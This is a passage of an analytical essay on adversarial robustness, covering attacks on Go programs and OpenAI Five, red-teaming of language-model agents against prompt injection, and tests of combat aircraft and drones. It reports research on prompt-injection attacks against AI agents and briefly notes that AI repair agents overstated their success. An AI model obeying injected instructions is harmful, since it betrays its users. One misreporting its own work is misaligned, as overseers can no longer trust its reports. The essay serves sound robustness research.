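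Very few teams found a method they could repeat. One team won ten games in a row. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once.

In Dota 2, each team tries to destroy the main building in the other's base, and computer-controlled soldiers advance along three lanes between the bases. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the most successful team played against OpenAI Five. The players spread out across the lanes and avoided group fights. They intercepted OpenAI Five's soldiers on the way to the team's base, which made the team's buildings much harder to destroy. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and make quick attacks on buildings. They also bought equipment for damaging buildings, and once OpenAI Five's main building was exposed, they destroyed it before OpenAI Five reacted.

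OpenAI's paper says the final system relied heavily on large group fights. Opponents who refused to fight may therefore have created situations that were rare in self-play. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a partly different explanation. He said that some components followed fixed scripts, a weakness that more training would not change, but that the system could still learn to deal with invisibility. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed without a test like the one that hid the blocker from the runner.

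These wins are weaker evidence than the Go results that a poor player can beat a strong system. GamesBeat reports that 115 players were on winning teams, and that 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. The first winning team was a professional one from Thailand, though some players accused it of cheating. Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed opponents. But the public had far fewer attempts than the Go adversaries. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, roughly 140 times as many as all the human teams played.

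OpenAI Five was also much easier to beat than its record against people suggests. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch with about a fifth of the computation, and this version won more than 98% of its games against the original. It was probably a better player in general, rather than one that exploited a single weakness.

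## Training repeatedly against new attackers

A developer who learns of an attack can add it to the planner's training. If each round of attack and defence removes some weaknesses and adds none, attackers should eventually run out of situations the planner mishandles. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly in Go, where programs learned to withstand the attacks used in their training but not new ones. OpenAI has reported better results for language models, but it did not train a new attacker against the finished model.

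### Adding attack positions to KataGo's training

In positional adversarial training, some self-play games start from positions that an attacker tends to produce. David Wu began training KataGo this way in December 2022, after the discovery of the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a ring of KataGo's stones. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo still plays both sides of these games, so the method does not require running an adversary.

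The defended networks stopped losing to the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against frozen copies of these networks. The table includes two earlier results for comparison. Its last column gives the compute used to train each adversary as a share of that used to train the network it attacked.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits a move | Adversary's wins | Share of computation |
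|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Tseng and colleagues give a different figure in their summary, where they write that fine-tuning raised the old adversary's win rate against the defended program from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. They do not say which network this was, but the share of computation best fits the attack on the May 2024 network. If so, the 92% probably comes from games with less search than those in the table.

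The May 2024 KataGo network had the most training against rings. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games. But after only 293 more GPU-days of training, an older adversary learned to beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring, and it was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

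The defence may still have reduced the number of rings that KataGo misjudges. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other shapes still worked. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had earlier beaten KataGo by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger ring, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

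### The gift attack

The gift attack does not involve a ring. It exploits a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position:

1. KataGo makes an unnecessary move that lets the adversary capture two stones.
2. KataGo now needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it.
3. One of the adversary's groups, which had been as good as captured, survives, and KataGo loses the game.

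KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. A person could avoid the trap by connecting the stones instead.

To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started training the adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered the ring attack. The resulting gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches with more than about 1,024 visits, probably because the damage follows only a few moves after the gift, where a longer search can find it. Pelrine could copy the attack against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

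The gift adversary never beat the undefended June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift games, which suggests that KataGo's later training did not create the weakness. The adversary had probably specialised in setting up the trap against one network, so its failure against another does not show that the other is safe.

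### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people to collect the positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, which they call iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. The network trained until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
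2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the improved network until it won most of its games at a chosen level of search or used up its budget.

In each round, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though every adversary was a weak player overall.

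The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The network had never trained against this adversary, because the experiment ended before another round of defensive training.

The ninth adversary had trained against all the earlier versions of the network, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final network alone. The first started from the early version used for the gift attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network and its practice opponents. The second started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. Both discovered new forms of the ring attack. Each still won at least 55% of games when it used 64 visits and the network used 512,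 so they could win without searching more than the network.

Nine rounds of training gave the network some protection against outside attackers when it used a lot of search. The amount of protection is uncertain because an adversary's progress can stall and then resume. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked against large amounts of search. The ninth adversary never trained against a network using more than 512 visits, but its attack often worked against one using 65,536.

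The defence also made the network somewhat weaker. The undefended network wins 66% of its games against the final defended one when both use 4,096 visits, although both are superhuman.

The compute used in each round gives some evidence on whether attacks were running out. The last column shows the most search the network used in the adversary's training games.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Network's highest visits |
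|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In the first three rounds, the adversary progressed to networks searching with at least 256 visits, using less than 450 GPU-days. Later adversaries either needed more compute or stalled against networks that barely searched, so attacks apparently became harder to find. But the ninth adversary beat every network in the series, even at high visits, so the networks from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were less secure than their own adversaries' poor results suggest. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had become stuck refining a mediocre attack. The GPU-day totals are also not fully comparable, because the researchers stopped the rounds for different reasons and could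 have saved about 420 GPU-days on the fourth attack with a better training schedule.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. These differences barely matter to a person, who can defend against all of the attacks by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. The networks had to learn the defence again for each new version. Variations on a single human idea can therefore keep producing situations that a network has not learned to handle.

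Different defences can also leave the same weaknesses. The ninth adversary won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had learned from Wu's hand-written positions. The adversary had never trained against that network.

Training may be able to cover nearly everything in a small enough game. The adversaries' characteristic attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11 points, and Wu considers the 8-by-8 game tentatively solved. However, the adversaries played only a small share of their training games on small boards, so they may have missed attacks that work there.

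### Why a known attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days of training and the defences took 282. This is partly because the defending network already played superhuman Go and received thousands of examples of the mistake it had to correct, while the adversary had to discover a mistake with no information about where to find one. The adversary's practice games also required running a large network with search.

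The attacker still has the advantage overall, because the defender has to use compute both to find each attack and to train against it. An average round took about 600 GPU-days. If 50 more versions of the ring attack remained and each needed its own round, removing them all would take about 30,000 GPU-days, more than the total used to produce the final network. An outsider would need to find only one of them. The real number of remaining attacks is unknown, and training against one might also stop others.

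Because each fixed attack was cheap to stop, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They suggest two routes to a robust program:

- Researchers could develop cheaper ways to find attacks, since the search for attacks was the bottleneck. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activity directly and so avoids having to find a game that causes the same disturbance.
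- Developers could supplement or replace adversarial training. Policy-space response oracles, or the equilibrium-seeking method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might discover the ring attack during ordinary training and remove the weakness. A program could also continue to learn while attackers probe it, so that they no longer have a fixed target.

The researchers tested neither route. The second would also change the problem, because every attack in their study relied on training against a frozen network.

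### Changing the network

All the Go programs known to share the ring weakness use, or probably use, convolutional networks. A convolutional network analyses the board starting from small neighbourhoods, so it might struggle with a ring that covers a large area. A transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, can compare distant parts of the board directly.

To test whether a transformer would be more robust than a convolutional network, Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go by self-play. They estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained only against a convolutional network won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but a fine-tuned version of that adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

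The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where distance should matter less. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only 1.7%. It also judged the original position correctly with 2,048 visits.

The new adversary was also highly effective against a convolutional network trained in a similar way, so the attack was not specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger players. At the same playing strength, the transformer may have been slightly less vulnerable.

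FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* suggests that the cause may lie in self-play or in the game itself. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *ResTNet* that networks can develop the weakness without self-play. They trained two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one alternating between convolutional and transformer blocks, on a million games between strong human amateurs. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

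The convolutional network usually lost, even though it had not learned from self-play. Human games, like self-play games, may contain too few rings for a network to learn to evaluate them. But the networks were small, so general weakness may explain some of the losses.

The mixed design clearly helped against this adversary. It also made the network a slightly better player, and the mixed network won 56.7% of its games against the convolutional one. But the adversary had trained against KataGo, so the result does not show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's December 2023 network had also resisted this adversary, but a new adversary later beat it.

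KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that provides game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks are much stronger and misread complicated fights less often. These improvements don't show that the networks judge rings correctly, and the earlier transformer's results are a reason for caution. It is still unknown whether an adversary could beat them.

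### Language models trained against attackers

OpenAI has tried to train language-model agents against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks. These agents carry out tasks by reading web pages, emails and files and by running commands. A prompt injection is text meant to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It can appear in third-party content that the agent reads, or in a direct message meant to override the developer's rules.

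In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained attacking and defending models together. The attacker could query a defender several times and revise its text before submitting a final attack, and earned a reward if that attack succeeded within the rules of the test. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not do well by refusing to act.

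In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and one that learned alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to held-out direct injections. The comparison may favour self-play somewhat, because many of the test attacks came from attackers trained in similar ways, though others came from frozen attackers and people.

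In preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Similarly, the varied opponents in AlphaStar's league exposed different weaknesses in the main agents.

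The researchers then trained GPT-Red, their strongest attacker, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. They included its attacks in the training of a new model, GPT-5.6. They tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of material that they had held out of its training:

| Held-out material | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each broad type of task, and all tasks for coding agents | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test |
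| New attacks by GPT-Red, with query access to GPT-5.6, in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for the same competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

These tests cover several kinds of novelty. For example, GPT-5.6 had not practised resisting injections in any coding tasks. Some scores could not reach 100% because of ambiguous cases and grading errors, but scores of 50% to 89% could still mean that many attacks succeed.

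The improvement was largest on injections that imitate a model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of them, while GPT-5.1, an older model trained without attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors, resisted 5.2%. Attackers trained in similar ways had produced many such injections, so this result is weaker evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack.

The test in which GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 is the closest to an adaptive attack. GPT-Red could adapt its approach to the model's responses, which is harder to withstand than a replayed attack. However, GPT-Red had stopped learning, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks. Wallace and colleagues do not report training any new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, which is the test that every defence failed in Go.

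### Attackers who can inspect the repair

The attacker has a further advantage if it can read the defence. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, using AI agents that attacked and repaired software. They chose five programs whose flaws had no published solutions, so the agents could not look up an answer. In the repeated contests, the attacker could read the defender's changes and the defender could see the attacker's earlier exploits. The agents used this information to adapt, without further training.

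Defenders changed the source code in 117 of the rounds in which they moved first. The attacker won 115 of these rounds and the defender won two. The attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or no longer worked properly, so the 115 wins may include rounds without a working repair. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, a repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the repair and a later attack succeeded.

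A separate experiment suggests that many of the repairs had never worked. In two of the five programs, repair attempts by seven AI systems averaged a score of zero, even when no attacker responded to them. Those two programs account for 25 of the attacker's 115 wins.

Heldt and colleagues found clearer evidence of incomplete repairs by running several exploits against the same version of a program. In 524 cases, the defender's version stopped the original exploit, but in 92 (18%) at least one other exploit still worked. Some of these versions were unfinished, and many came from the same session, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished repairs. The result does show that stopping the known attack is a poor test of whether a flaw is gone.

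Defenders also tended to overrate their work. They claimed complete success in twelve repair attempts on the unpublished flaws, but nine of those did not get full marks in the external tests. The developer of a planning system would face the same problem if the system that proposed a fix also judged whether it worked.

Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, ran a similar contest with two simulated robots. Coding agents wrote programs that interfered with a robot's software, while another agent wrote a defence. After each of eight generations, the two sides saw each other's tested code and revised their own. The attackers already had access to the robot's internal messages, so the study did not test whether they could gain that access.

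The first robot was a car on an empty 60-metre route. All five attacks in the second generation stopped it from finishing in time. The defender then added a backup driving program, and the car reached its goal in all five matches of the third generation. In the fourth, an attacker exploited a safety rule in that program and caused a collision. Over all 40 matches, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed six times.

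The second robot, a humanoid, had to walk three metres. It always succeeded when it was not attacked, with or without the defence running. Thirty of the 40 attacks stopped it when it had no defence. The researchers ran each of these 30 attacks three times against the defence, and the robot reached its goal in 11 of the 90 trials. Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the defences fixed particular failures without producing lasting robustness. Each robot had only one series of eight generations, so the study cannot show whether a longer contest would eventually favour the defender.

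### Why the results differ

Differences in test design could explain much of the contrast between Go and GPT-5.6. If Tseng and colleagues had tested their final Go network only against the adversaries it had practised on, they would have reported that it lost a few percent of its games. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in a somewhat harder test, because it could revise its attacks. But that rate may be a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed after training against GPT-5.6 for weeks.

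A low attack success rate can also understate the risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The risk would be lower if most tasks were completely secure and a few accounted for all the successes.

GPT-5.6 may also have learned a more general defence because its training attacks were more varied. GPT-Red trained on many kinds of task and against many defenders. In the nine-round Go experiment, each adversary started from the one before it and faced a single network, and all nine attacked rings. The gift attack came from an adversary with a different, early starting point, which suggests that a wider choice of starting points could expose more weaknesses, though another adversary with the same starting point found a ring attack. Researchers could test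 the effect of variety by repeating the Go experiment with several adversaries and several networks in each round.

The tasks also differ. A language model can resist many prompt injections by ignoring instructions from sources that have no authority to give them. It still has to recognise those instructions, but it doesn't need a separate response to each trick. A Go program cannot ignore its opponent's moves and has to judge each position correctly. People have a simple way to deal with rings, though, so the difficulty may lie in how the networks learn. A software repair has to block every route to a flaw while keeping the program useful, which may help explain why repairs often failed.

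These explanations could all be true, and the published results do not show how much each contributes. To separate them, researchers could freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it, starting from a model other than GPT-Red. If the new attacker still succeeded less than 4% of the time after extensive training, the variety of attacks or the nature of the task would be the more likely explanation. The choice of test would better explain GPT-5.6's good results if the attacker's success rate rose sharply, as the Go adversaries' win rates did.

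## What simulators leave out: combat aircraft and drones

The adversaries that beat defended Go programs still had to play legal Go moves. Outside a board game, an opponent may do something that the simulator has no action, sensor effect or rule to represent, just as Gigaflow could not represent a car spinning after a crash. Suppose a combat simulator has no flares, the burning decoys that draw heat-seeking sensors away from an aircraft. Adversaries trained in it could not release flares, and estimating the missing mass from simulated fights would not reveal the gap, because flares have zero probability in the simulator.

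### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a series of simulated dogfights called the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. An agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat seven other teams' agents and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. Both sides could use only guns.

The simulator gave the agent the exact position and movement of the other aircraft, while the pilot had to keep the opponent in sight. The agent also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce excellent manoeuvring when perception is perfect, but much weaker evidence of robustness, because the pilot had only five fights to find a weakness.

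The trials supported a larger programme to put such agents in real aircraft. According to DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution*, pilots must be able to trust an autonomous system in dogfights within visual range before it moves on to longer-range combat. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. When DARPA announced the flights in 2024, it did not say who had won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

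These flights tested the agents with real air, real delays and a real aircraft's responses, but they tested perception less completely. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says earlier autonomy tests relied more heavily on simulated information about the target (cited in Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

In April 2026, the Air Force replaced some of that simulated information with data from a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet trainer and passed its measurements to the agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. This was an advance because the agent had to work with the sensor's errors.

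However, Ryan does not say how many attempts failed or how freely the T-38's pilot could manoeuvre. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 independent successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%. That figure would apply only to targets that behaved like the T-38. A pilot who was free to hide from the infrared sensor or release flares might cause many more failures.

### The 2026 tests at longer range

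The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind research aircraft, but a programme called VENOM converts standard F-16s so that AI agents can fly them too. DARPA (2026) reports that the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot use a switch to hand over control or take it back. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first flights, in June 2026, checked that the modified aircraft worked properly, and that an agent took control about a month later while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit.

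DARPA's announcement describes no opposing aircraft and gives no results or failures. The flights show that an agent can control a standard fighter but provide no evidence about how it would handle an opponent. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports that the tests will expand from single aircraft to several at once over the next 12 to 24 months.

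VENOM aircraft will test agents from another DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AIR concerns combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors to locate the enemy. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes this as the next step now that AI systems routinely fly mock dogfights at close range.

DARPA's *AIR* lists the problems that earlier research avoided:

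- working with fully integrated sensors
- fighting in larger groups
- adapting to changing conditions in situations with no fixed set of possibilities
- predicting events with uncertain knowledge of both sides, including the effects of deception

An agent trained in a simulator that always gives it the enemy's true position cannot learn to discount a false one. *BAE Systems' Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* describes the company's contract to use machine learning to model existing sensors and electronic warfare. The programme aims to build models that include estimates of their own uncertainty and improve as more data arrive.

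Better models will let agents practise against more kinds of deception, but engineers can model an enemy's jammer accurately only if they know how it works, and an enemy has good reason to keep its best methods secret until a war. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in real warfare and how far pilots can trust it.

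Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, has flown its own AI agents at these longer ranges. Sällström (2026), in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*, reported on 3 November that the agents had controlled a Gripen E fighter in test flights. Saab had previously flown an agent from the German company Helsing. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, Saab's agents accumulated millions of hours in simulation, and one then flew the aircraft autonomously in combat scenarios beyond visual range.

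Halldale describes this ability as validated under real flight conditions, which is reasonable if it means that the agent's software worked on an operational fighter. But neither report says whether the opponent was a real or simulated aircraft, how freely it could act, or how often the agent lost. Saab plans to fly the agents in a broader range of scenarios.

None of these flights is evidence of robustness against a hostile pilot. A stronger test would freeze the agent, let experienced pilots study its earlier fights, and have them fly against it repeatedly using any safe tactic they choose. The testers would then publish every loss and its cause. It would be too expensive to fly as many real fights as the roughly one million games that the cyclic adversary needed against KataGo. Pilots could instead look for weaknesses in a simulated copy and test the most promising attacks in real flights,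 though they would also need to fly tactics that the simulator cannot represent.

### A drone that chased the wrong target

Researchers have published much more detail about small drones. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, built an interceptor from a model aircraft with a wingspan of 1.7 metres. The system works in three steps:

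1. A program finds the target in the image from a single camera and draws a box around it.
2. A filter combines successive boxes into an estimate of the target's position and speed. When the camera loses the target, the filter continues to predict where it is.
3. The policy uses this estimate and the interceptor's own motion to set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second.

The policy learned entirely in simulation. The researchers gave the simulated camera realistic faults, including noise, delays, bounding boxes that covered only part of the target, and periods with no detection. The simulated target was much simpler, a point that moved at a constant speed or accelerated and never reacted to the interceptor.

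In flight tests, the researchers first projected virtual targets onto the camera image, which let them test the controller without relying on the detection program. They then used a second aircraft of the same type, which flew a rectangular course on autopilot while its pilot used the control sticks to dodge.

| Target | Attempts | Successful interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 |
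| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 |
| Real, evading | 6 | 3 |

The three interceptions of the real aircraft are encouraging, because no target had dodged during training. They are not quite comparable with the four interceptions of the moving virtual target, where success meant coming within 3 metres. The pilots took over near the real aircraft to prevent a collision. Its flight log was corrupted, so van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated the distances from video as 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, although the closest approach was probably smaller in the last two cases.

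One of the failures against the real aircraft was clearly a failure of perception. The detection program and the people on the ground both mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target, and the policy flew normally toward the wrong object. A better policy could not have intercepted the target, because it would have received the same wrong information. The detection program also had difficulty when the interceptor approached from behind, where the target looked very thin, especially against a cluttered background.

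Two of the failures against the moving virtual target probably involved both perception and planning. The researchers believe that the filter estimated a target position far outside the range the policy had seen in training. The policy then steered away from the target. A policy that recognised the estimate as implausible might have held its course until a better one arrived.

Training also left out what happens after the interceptor reaches its target, because each simulated chase ended at that point. In several real flights, the aircraft passed through a virtual target and then turned sharply to find it again. This omission does little harm in an interceptor designed to explode on reaching its target, but a similar one could matter in an aircraft that has to fly home.

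An adaptive opponent could also exploit a weakness that the researchers found in simulation. The policy had trained mainly on chases from behind and succeeded in 83% of them. When the target approached at 45 degrees from head-on, its success rate fell to 47%. A target that noticed the interceptor early enough could turn to create that approach. The simulator can represent this situation, so the developers could correct the weakness with more varied training.

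### Nets, walls and a target that stayed still

Training against an evader that learns should prepare an interceptor for more difficult targets. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a drone with a net to catch another drone that was learning to escape. They compared it with two hand-written methods. Pure pursuit flies straight at the target, while proportional navigation also accounts for the target's motion. The table shows how often each caught the target within ten seconds in a large simulated arena.

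| Interceptor | Hovering target | Scripted evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned policy | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

The learned policy was best against the learned evader but missed a hovering drone about four times out of five, usually because it ran out of time. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had rarely encountered a stationary target, because its training opponent was always trying to escape. It also received only the target's current position and speed, so it could not distinguish a target that had been still for a while from one that was about to flee.

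This was a failure of planning, since the simulator gave the policy the target's exact position. The simulator also allowed drones to hover, so the gap was in the training. The interceptor had trained only against the latest version of its opponent, and Gavin and colleagues expect that more varied opponents would help. In a smaller arena, where training had probably included more targets that were nearly stationary, the learned policy caught the hovering drone 90.7% of the time.

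The researchers then flew the small-arena policy on a real drone indoors. The drone made seven catches in 28 seconds without crashing, but the evader was simulated. Cameras around the room measured the real drone's position, as they did when Tang and colleagues flew their pursuit policies. The demonstration therefore tested whether the policy could control a real drone, but not whether the drone could see a target or how the policy would handle a physical opponent's behavior.

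*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) extended the work to three interceptors, again in simulation. Interceptors trained against a scripted evader caught it in 65.2% of tests, but caught the strongest learned evader in only 3.5%. Those trained against a prioritised pool of past opponents caught the scripted evader in 88.1% of tests and the learned one in 88.4%.

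But those results depend on an artificial boundary. In early experiments, the evader learned to stay near the arena walls, where the interceptors tended not to follow because they lost points for leaving the arena. To encourage agile flight in the middle, the researchers penalised the evader for entering a zone beside each wall. The interceptors then learned to push it toward the edge of that zone and wait for it to turn back.

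A drone over an open field has no such penalty and could fly straight across the line. An interceptor that relied on the drone turning back might fly to the wrong place. More training under the same rule would reinforce that reliance, and adversaries trained under it would be unlikely to expose the problem. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that the arena and the evader's restricted area are strong assumptions that affect how the drones behave.

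### Taking away the planner's actions

An opponent can also change what the planner can do, for example by damaging a control surface or jamming a radio. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied this in small games. The planner and its opponent first learned by self-play. An attacker then learned which legal action to remove in each situation, while the planner kept training with the actions that remained.

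Kuhn poker shows how damaging this can be. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and each player gets one card. A player facing a bet can "pass", which folds the hand, or "bet", which calls. The attacker learned to remove "pass" when the planner held the jack, so the planner had to call with the worst card, and to remove "bet" when the planner held the king, so it had to fold the best card.

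Kujur approximates the average loss from removing an action in situation h as

loss ≈ ρ(h) · [Q(h, a*) − Q(h, a_f)]

where ρ(h) is the probability of reaching the situation, Q is the expected result after an action, a* is the best action and a_f is the one the planner has to take instead. If a situation arises in 10% of games and the forced action costs 3 points, the loss is about 0.3 points a game. Removing an action in a situation that arises in 1% of games and costs 10 points would lose only 0.1.

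Random removal often affects situations where little is at stake. In the largest poker game, which had 5,531 situations for the planner, the planner averaged −0.09 points a hand with all its actions, −0.63 with random removals and −3.00 when the attacker chose what to remove. In a chase on a small grid, always removing "up" did no harm because the planner found another route, but an attacker that chose which move to remove at each position lowered the planner's average result from 0.70 to −0.58.

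Kujur also compared an opponent that kept learning during the attack with one frozen before it began. In Kuhn poker, the planner averaged −0.975 against the learning opponent and −0.841 against the frozen one, with margins of error of 0.09 and 0.36. These ranges overlap, so the experiment does not establish a difference, though a larger loss against the learning opponent would make sense because it can discover how to exploit the forced moves.

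Practice with the missing actions did not restore the planner's performance in Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game:

| When the attacker removed actions | Planner's average result |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the final test | −0.58 |
| During further training and the test | −2.65 |
| Throughout new training and the test | −2.71 |

The planner did worse after training without the actions than when it lost them unexpectedly, probably because its opponent was training too. Some of the drop in performance may also be unavoidable, because no policy can win if it has to give up its king. Comparing each result with the best achievable under the same removals would distinguish bad planning from a hopeless position.

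Removing actions at random during training gave limited protection. In one set of tests, the average result was −2.45 after ordinary training and −1.82 after training with random removal, again with overlapping margins of error. Training with a collection of longer-lasting random removals gave −2.64, no improvement. Kujur concludes that a defence should preserve alternatives in the situations where losing an action harms performance most.

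These games had at most five actions, and the main attacker could see the planner's private cards and change the rules directly. Few real opponents have that much control. But even when the attacker saw only public information, the attack still did more damage than random removal, with an average result of −1.71 compared with −0.98. An enemy who can jam a drone's radio only briefly might likewise do the most harm by waiting until the drone needs the radio.

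### Marines, cardboard boxes and jammers

People can defeat a system without practising on a simulator or a copy of it. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test with US Marines. Engineers spent several days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected.

All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking people, and these five did not look enough like them.

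The failure was in perception, so a planner using the system's output would have had no person to respond to, however well it had learned to deal with intruders. The case is an anecdote, but it shows how little an attacker may need to know. The Marines had watched the system's training and could guess what it had left out. They already understood that a person can move without walking, so they did not need the thousands of attempts that a learned adversary would have needed.

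In the war in Ukraine, each side has repeatedly changed the conditions the other faces. Many small attack drones depend on a radio link to a human operator, so both sides jam the signals. Operators have responded by changing frequencies and using drones that can follow a chosen target without the link for the last part of the flight. Since 2024, both sides have also flown drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries video and commands without radio. Troops have in turn hung nets over roads to catch drones they can no longer jam.

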